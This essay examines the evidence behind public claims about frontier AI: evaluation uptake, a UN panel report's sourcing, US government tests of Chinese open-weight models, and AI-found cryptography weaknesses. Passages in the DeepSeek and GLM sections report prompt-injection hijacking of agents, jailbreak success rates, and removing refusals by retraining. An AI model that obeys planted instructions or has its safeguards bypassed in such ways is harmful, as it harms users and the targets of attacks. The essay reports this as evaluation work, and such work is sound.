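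Publishing a finding does not make a company respond to it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which looked for public evidence that companies respond to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

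They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

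They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found effects on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one involved binding action.

The 86% may overstate the share of dangers that companies ignored, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as not having responded, and AISI's work with developers often happens in private. The New York Times article describes Davies's team sharing problems with the companies, and the UK government presents AISI's findings as part of its day-to-day dealings with them. Even so, quiet fixes would have to be very common for the companies' overall response to be good. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of those that posed a significant risk.

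The study's findings may also be too favourable to the companies in one respect. Casper and colleagues used the developers' frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so they would have excluded a danger that no framework recognises. A developer that defines danger narrowly will have fewer findings against it.

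## The UN scientific panel's report on AI

Few governments have an institute that can test a frontier model, so most depend on others' accounts of what these models can do. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give all member states a shared scientific assessment. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

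The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. It is an official assessment, but the panel had full discretion over the content, and the report does not represent the UN's views. The panel reviewed existing research and did not test any models.

Section 2.1 of the report warns that developers know much more about their systems than anyone else and largely design the methods for evaluating them, while government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The panel writes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

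The panel cites only the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for this warning. Bengio also chaired that report, so the two are not independent sources for it. The remark about government experts is probably true of most countries, but not of Britain, where AISI published its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### The sources of the box on hacking

A two-page box on "dangerous cybercapabilities" shows how the panel handled company evidence. The box is mainly about Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Its three references are Anthropic's announcement of the project, the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Mozilla's May 2026 post *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* lists Mozilla as a Glasswing partner.

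The box gives five examples of what the models did, and four of them have no reference at all.

| Claim in the box | Reference given | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| In April, AI developers and large companies began using new models to find software flaws | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| A model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system | None | Anthropic, whose announcement has the same details |
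| A model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program | None | Anthropic, whose announcement has the same details |
| A model turned publicly disclosed Linux flaws into working attacks | None | Unclear: Anthropic's announcement describes Linux flaws that the model found itself |
| Firefox security fixes rose to 423 in April | Mozilla | Mozilla's own records |
| Models scored 83.1% on CyberGym, an academic hacking benchmark | None | The score is that of Mythos Preview |
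| Advanced models might help people create biological threats | 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues |

The wording of the box obscures how much of it comes from one company. It names Anthropic once and then refers to "advanced preview models", "a frontier model" and "2026 frontier preview models", although 83.1% is the score of a single model. A reader could easily think that several developers had reported similar results. The panel generalises in the same way elsewhere, writing that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code but citing only a blog post by Google's chief executive.

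The claims may still be true without references. Anthropic describes the OpenBSD flaw as patched, and OpenBSD's code is public, so the panel could have cited the patch without relying on Anthropic's account. The Linux example is more confusing because the box lists it among models' discoveries of "previously unknown" flaws but also says the flaws were already public. The panel may have had a different Anthropic experiment in mind, but readers cannot tell without a reference.

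The panel gives a reference for its Firefox example but misreports what Mozilla wrote. According to the box, advanced models "drove a 1,000% surge" in security fixes, from 20 to 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. That is a rise of between 1,300% and 2,000%, and the models did not find all 423 flaws. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in one release, and people outside Mozilla reported 41. Mozilla divides the other 111 roughly equally among further finds by Mythos Preview, finds by other models, and finds by other techniques such as fuzzing, which tests whether large amounts of unusual input make a program fail. The models therefore found about 345 flaws, or 82% of the total. Compared with 30 fixes a month, 345 is a rise of 1,050%, which is close to the panel's percentage, but the panel did not say it was counting only flaws found by models.

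Anthropic makes a similar slip on its product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, which describes Mozilla's 271 fixes as more than 20 times the browser's monthly average. On Mozilla's figures for 2025, they are 9 to 14 times the average. Only the April total of 423, which includes flaws found without AI, could be 20 times the average.

The report's 386 references do not include AISI's test of Mythos Preview. The panel does cite a paper on multi-step cyberattacks, but only as an example of more realistic testing, and the paper predates the model. AISI's results came from testers who had run the model themselves, and they would have supported the panel's view that hacking abilities were advancing quickly. Citing them would also have let the panel add the caveat that the simulated networks had no active defenders. The results could not have confirmed the flaws in OpenBSD or FFmpeg.

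The panel also relied on Anthropic elsewhere in the report. It says that countering malicious hacking will depend partly on adopting AI for defence, and cites two web pages by Anthropic, which sells AI for defence. In a passage on the dangers of open-source models, it cites Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign as evidence that such models could help people generate sophisticated malware. But the attackers in that campaign used Claude, a closed model, and relied on common hacking tools. The passage's other reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also took its account of the campaign from Anthropic.

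The UN report also lacks the asterisks that mark company references in the International AI Safety Report.

### Davi Ottenheimer's charge of a closed circle

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, criticized the box in *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, posted on his blog, flyingpenguin, during the Geneva meeting. He called its sources "an entirely closed circle of three self-interested documents" and pointed out that the panel had warned against such evidence twenty pages earlier.

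He is largely right about the box, but he made some mistakes. The panel cites one of the three documents he lists, a technical page by Anthropic, elsewhere and not in the box. He also wrote that the panel cited nothing published after Anthropic's launch on 7 April, but it cited Mozilla's post, which is from May. The panel did overlook Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, also from May. flyingpenguin presents this omission as favourable to Anthropic, but the update contained larger totals as well as the results of outside checks, so it is not clear that leaving it out helped the company.

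Ottenheimer also objected that the UN had published the executive summary in six languages but the full report in only two, so many ministries would read "pure vendor claims" without the context. The summary has no references, which is a weakness, but it does not mention Mythos or any of the box's five examples.

Mozilla is a second source for what Mythos Preview did in Firefox, though not for what it did in OpenBSD. Mozilla had early access to the model and gained publicity from the results, but it also had to admit that its browser contained hundreds of security flaws. It published details of a dozen of them, which other specialists can examine.

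### What AISLE's experiment showed

Ottenheimer's most serious accusation is that the panel ignored contrary evidence from AISLE, a security company. He wrote that AISLE had "disproven" that the OpenBSD flaw was an example of what only frontier models can do. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it has a commercial reason to argue that customers do not need Mythos.

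In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes the experiment. AISLE took two of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it in a single request without tools. Most were open-weight, but at least one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was not. All eight found the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code "robust".

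The UN box does not mention the FreeBSD flaw, so the result that bears directly on it is one success in eight.

The FreeBSD result is also weaker than it looks. After a reader raised the problem, AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD code before and after the fix, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code. A report of a flaw was therefore only 1.5 times as likely on the original code as on the fixed code, which would raise an estimated 10% chance of a flaw to about 14%. Three of the models reported a flaw every time, so their verdicts alone could not distinguish the two versions. They did get some details of the original flaw right, such as roughly how much data would fit in memory before it overflowed.

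Fort is more careful than Ottenheimer. He calls the kind of results Anthropic described "real" and says his tests do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. None of the models came up with Mythos Preview's method of splitting its FreeBSD attack across 15 separate requests. Judging an isolated piece of code is also much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands of files.

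Later tests of the search problem had mixed results. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that a simple scanning tool found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, even with a very small model. In OpenBSD, the tool produced only candidates for new flaws. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the tool on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed at first to miss the FreeBSD flaw, but a second run complicated that conclusion. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the same cybersecurity bugs Anthropic showcased* describes a test by another firm, Vidoc, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In August, after the UN report, a researcher wrote in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that he had replicated the frontier models' findings with older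 Claude models and an open-weight model, using software he built to direct them.

This evidence is consistent with the box's statement that a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but it casts doubt on whether such work requires a restricted model. That doubt is relevant to the panel's claim that advanced capabilities are concentrated "within a sophisticated tier of the technology sector". AISLE had published its first results in April, and the panel should have mentioned them because its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

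Sceptics can also count the same evidence more than once. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Ottenheimer, Bruce Schneier, Gary Marcus and Cal Newport had all quoted AISLE's experiment. Treating their opinions as four separate findings would mean counting one company's test four times.

### Whether METR's measure is "developer-adjacent"

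A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a broader criticism in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that the panel had called developers' self-assessment a structural weakness and then relied on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrected for this. The criticism clearly applies to the box on hacking. But one of their examples, the rate at which AI agents are becoming able to complete longer tasks, is a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

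METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and calculates how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The panel reports that time horizons have been doubling every four to seven months and that, at this rate, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

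The panel does not mention the 50% success rate, so "complete" slightly overstates what the models can do. A model with a one-week horizon would still fail half of the week-long tasks. The range of doubling times also matters. A model with a four-hour horizon would need about 3.3 doublings to reach a 40-hour working week, which would take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

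METR chooses the tasks, times the people, runs the models and publishes the results. Developers control access to unreleased models, but METR can test released ones as an ordinary customer. "Developer-adjacent" is therefore fair only in the loose sense that METR studies companies' products and may want early access to them, which is also true of AISI. The term is misleading if it equates METR's measurements with a company's score for its own model. Tucker and colleagues do not define the term or say which connection worries them. They also call the doubling time a forecast, but METR measured a past trend and the panel extended it into the future.

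The panel's reference list includes METR's work three times, as a 2025 web post, the later academic paper and a page of updated results. The panel's chart of the same measure comes from Epoch AI, which had analysed METR's data. A reader might mistake these for several studies that agree, although they all depend on METR's tasks and timings.

Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticize the report for omitting information about the panel itself. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. It lists members' countries but not their employers, and includes no declarations of individual interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five researchers,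 served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

### What "independently verified" covers

In the United Nations (2026) press release on the report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's under-secretary-general for digital technologies, said that "those realities are now on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". He was referring to unequal access to AI and its benefits, not to hacking. The evidence on unequal access depends much less on developers, because the panel could draw on the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and UN agencies. But the panel had reviewed published studies, not verified them. Gill is also not an outside judge, because he coordinates the panel's secretariat, although the staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content.

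The press release elsewhere calls the whole report an "independent scientific assessment", and a reader could easily assume that "verified" applies to all of it. Ressa encouraged a similar reading of the box on hacking at the launch. A journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa answered that the panel did not make recommendations, mentioned the box on Mythos, and added, "The facts are there."

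Ressa also described the report as the minimum on which all the members agreed, and said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. This agreement helps show that a finding does not depend on national politics, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic described its model correctly. If 40 members relied on the same few company documents and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent sources.

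The panel had little time. It first met in March, met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and wrote the report in what Ressa called "about a month and a half". It put off consulting outside experts more widely until later, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had gone through several rounds of outside review. A reviewer from Mozilla would probably have noticed the mistake about Firefox.

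The co-chairs acknowledged some of these limits. Ressa said the figures ran only through May, and Bengio called for more investment in safety and security research outside the companies that build the models. The short timetable helps explain why the panel missed AISI's and AISLE's results, although both had been public since April. The timetable is a weaker excuse for the examples without references, since the panel had already cited Anthropic's announcement in the same box and needed only to repeat the reference number.

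## US government tests of DeepSeek's open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, so a government can test the models on its own computers without DeepSeek's permission or help. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, did this in 2025. The centre is now called NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published its evaluations of Chinese models under the name CAISI.

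### The evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (sets of test tasks), some public and others that CAISI had built privately. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* names universities and federal agencies as partners in that work, but no AI company. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's online service, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

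CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Another finding was that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified this cheaper model as GPT-5 mini.

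The differences in security were larger. An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's training, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

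How far DeepSeek trailed depends on which American model it is compared with. In a table CAISI published that December, V3.1 is behind GPT-5 on all eight benchmarks, scoring 40% against 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But V3.1 beats Opus 4 on two mathematics tests and, very narrowly, on graduate-level science. It also beats gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight. On these scores, a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers and wasn't worried about security could reasonably have preferred DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek had just released V3.2, which CAISI did not test.

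The jailbreak figures may not be directly comparable either. Developers of closed models can add filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers them, whereas downloaded weights come without any. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, CAISI tested the safeguards of the closed American models with their filters on, while the Chinese models had none. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the gap between 94% and 8% reflects both the models' training and the filters around them. The gap would still be useful to a business choosing between an American online service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but it would not show how much worse DeepSeek's training was.

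### The Commerce Department's interest

DeepSeek could not influence the tests, but the government running them had a stake in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His own testers at CAISI had expressly avoided such a conclusion. According to MeriTalk, they described the results as preliminary, acknowledged methodological limitations and said that including a model did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general".

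President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. The centre's mandate also includes assessing "adversary" systems, serving as the AI industry's main contact in government and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. These aims can influence which models the centre tests and which results it puts first, even if nobody alters a score. NIST's list of the centre's publications since June 2025 includes reports on Chinese models but none devoted to an American one. The reports on Chinese models use American models as the standard of comparison.

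The tester's own judgement matters most in measuring the Chinese Communist Party's influence on answers, because someone in the US government had to approve the list of party narratives to test for. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. The result also depends on the language of the question. In the December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

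### How the findings changed

CAISI's later reports contained several results that did not suit Lutnick's message.

| Model | Published | Standing against American models | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Few downloads in its first month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | Usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini |
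| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the best models at hacking | Did not refuse to carry out attacks |

CAISI (2026) reached the opposite finding on cost for V4 Pro, which was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. It also resisted automated searches for a working hijacking attack for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American ones. However, it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without a stated malicious purpose. These security results don't show that DeepSeek had improved, because Z.ai is a different company. But CAISI probably wasn't only trying to make Chinese models look bad, since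 it included favourable results.

Official tests also corrected exaggeration in the other direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten leading American models in tests of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On The Last Ones, the simulated attack AISI had used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. Both results can be right, because coding a web page and attacking a network are different skills.

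### What "eight months behind" means

CAISI calculates the lag with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed at close to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

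The single figure averages over large differences between subjects. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 on abstract reasoning. An evaluator who cared mainly about mathematics would have reported a much shorter lag.

V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate is more credible, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and because two of them were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions. CAISI built one of these two, a software test called PortBench. V4 Pro scored 44% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but the gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, where they scored 74% and 81%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, or PortBench may happen to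 suit American models, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the questions.

Criticism of the 2025 evaluation focused on SWE-bench Verified. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores on several knowledge tests were close to DeepSeek's own, but that its SWE-bench scores were far from the accepted ones. CAISI has since acknowledged that it tends to get lower scores on this benchmark than other evaluators, which it says is probably due to its prompts, its token limits and the software that lets the model use tools. For V4 Pro, it used the same token limits and software for every model. This makes the comparison fairer, though a model may still do worse with unfamiliar software.

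OpenAI developed both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, another benchmark in the V4 Pro evaluation. V4 Pro was only seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the first and five points behind on the second, though it should have done especially badly on both if OpenAI's tests favoured American models. ExploitBench is a greater concern. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built this hacking benchmark with support from Anthropic, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from it alone. Its 41 tasks all involve flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. AISI and CAISI disclosed this and gave the score a wider margin of error.

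### What CAISI still needs from American developers

CAISI can download a Chinese model, but it depends on American companies for access to most of the models it uses for comparison. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, it used Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the unreleased Mythos Preview without their usual filters, which presumably required the developers' cooperation. Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos Preview to provide could also affect how far behind a Chinese model appeared.

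Testing a model through an online service also means sending the questions through somebody else's computers. An American company could in principle learn what is in CAISI's private tests, while DeepSeek and Z.ai never receive the questions. Contracts may forbid the American companies from using the questions, but those companies still have more opportunity to prepare.

CAISI uses some information from Chinese developers. It follows their recommended settings and reruns one or two of their published tests to check that it has set up the model correctly. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. These steps help CAISI avoid underestimating the model. The GLM-5.2 report lists Z.ai's claims separately from CAISI's own results.

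### The accusation of copying

Weights do not come with a record of the training data, so they are little help in settling a frequent American accusation that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security firm Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which the official test had measured but not explained.

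Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a statement from DeepSeek about an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek said that web pages used to train V3's base version contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such material in the final phase of that training. The statement does not cover later stages of training or newer models.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. The American companies would hold the records of those accounts, so the investigators probably relied on company evidence at some point. CAISI's scores are unaffected because they measure what a model can do, however it learned to do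 it.

### How Anthropic and Congress used the tests of GLM-5.3

An American developer cited CAISI directly in the dispute over Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai released the model in August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had by then warned publicly about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

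Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that assessment alongside Anthropic's own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes "substantial commercial interests" in the wider dispute over open models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants more open American models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours caution.

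CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.3, so its assessment was a second piece of evidence about the model's hacking ability. The House committees then made the assessment seem to support more than it did. They wrote that "an American frontier AI developer" had found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, then cited CAISI's finding. The passage did not name the developer, Anthropic, which had also built Mythos Preview. CAISI's ranking does not confirm Anthropic's comparison. GLM-5.2 had also probably been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, yet it scored only 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview.

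The committees, which had consulted frontier developers during their investigation, also concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

### What public weights allow

Other governments can test an open-weight model too. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If CAISI exaggerated a Chinese model's weaknesses or dangers to suit the Commerce Department, testers elsewhere could discover it. This protects against a government's bias much better than a statement of independence does, although it works less well for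 results from private benchmarks.

CAISI has not run all the tests that access to a model's weights makes possible. An attacker with the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place, and acknowledged that its results were therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

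Testing after publication also comes too late to prevent a release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model came out, by which time anyone could have downloaded it. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, but because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of hacking tests. Even testing after publication depends on developers continuing to publish their weights. The House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. CAISI would then need permission to test those models too.

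## The cryptography findings of late 2026

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test of an open-weight model. A published mathematical proof is even easier to check, because the reader doesn't need the model that found it. In late 2026, AI developers announced two sets of findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent a message. Anthropic published the first in full on 30 November. Anthropic and OpenAI announced the second on 5 December, after telling the US government, but did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

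### The open findings on lattices

Much of the internet's security relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore issued replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes lattices as high-dimensional grids that are easy to navigate with a secret key and very hard without one.

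The lattices in NIST's standards have an algebraic structure that makes them efficient but may also make them easier to attack. One of Anthropic's four papers describes how a quantum computer could exploit that structure. The other three strengthen the theoretical case for lattice systems, particularly those without the structure.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, explained the attack the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Let *n* be the size of each structured component of the lattice and *k* the number of components. Ignoring smaller factors, the cost of the attack grows as

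*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this growth is "quasi-polynomial", which is much slower than exponential growth. In the simplest case, *n*^(log₂ *n*), raising *n* from 256 to 1,024 increases the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰ operations, whereas 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* instead to become more secure, which increases the computation the new attack needs. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions. Older attacks need much less computation and are still far from feasible. The new attack therefore does not currently threaten the standards, but CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon, and Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

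### How outsiders could check them

*Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (Basis Desk, 2026) reported that Anthropic's proofs are in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A user writes out the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the ones before. Anyone can run the kernel on their own computer, so they do not have to trust Anthropic or its model.

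They do have to check that the theorem means what its author says it means. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog about earlier findings, warns that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is stated, so they often need human experts. For example, a theorem about an attack's speed depends on what counts as one step. If the definition let a single step do unlimited work, the kernel would accept the proof, but the result would have no practical meaning.

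A proof of how the attack scales also doesn't establish how much computation it would take to break ML-KEM. CIRG estimated that separately, with some help from AI models. Anthropic had given several CIRG members the results on 16 November, so they depended on the company for early access but not for their conclusion. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and NIST chose them as standards, so CIRG and NIST both have some reason to defend them. This matters less than it would if the finding were secret, because a sceptic can redo the estimate from the published papers.

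NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG was more cautious, advising users to choose the highest security level their application can support and urging NIST to standardise more systems with different mathematical foundations. Both wanted the move to post-quantum cryptography to continue.

One part of CIRG's assessment rests on Anthropic's word. The company said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this, along with the supporting theorems, as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices are secure. But a failed search leaves no proof to check, and its value as evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a weakness exists. A failed search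 that had a 70% chance of finding the weakness would lower that estimate to 7%, while one that had only a 10% chance would lower it to 18%. CIRG asked AI developers to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had devoted to each. These details would help outsiders judge such a search.

### Who told whom about the secret findings

The public first heard of the second set of findings from the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, issued two statements on 2 December, one jointly with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

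| Date | Who told whom | Message |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government | Each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| 2 December | The three US agencies told the public | AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some systems in use |
| 2 December | The NSA told operators of sensitive government networks | They should "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography |
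| 2 December | Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, told the public | They strongly supported the government's guidance |
| By 3 December | A US partner told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through classified channels | There had been a discovery |
| 3 December | The NCSC told journalists | The discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI told the public | The US warning had referred to their findings |

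On 2 December, eight companies backed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which did not mention that two of them had supplied findings behind it. The signatories were Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matishak and Martin (2026), writing in *Feds* that day, could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice papers. A reader could have counted the US government and the eight companies as nine independent sources of concern, although the government had learned of the weaknesses from two of the companies. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing. How much the other five companies knew is not public.

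Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared this up in a joint statement. They linked to the NSA's notice and wrote that the government had "referred to these discoveries". They were careful not to claim that the NSA had verified anything, but the link still gives their account some of the agency's authority. They also disclosed that they had consulted the government closely on what to reveal and when.

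That consultation makes it harder to count the reassurances as separate, since they could all be repetitions of one assessment. The US agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat", the NCSC said there was "no immediate threat", and the companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The headline of Johnson (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, then repeated the companies' version.

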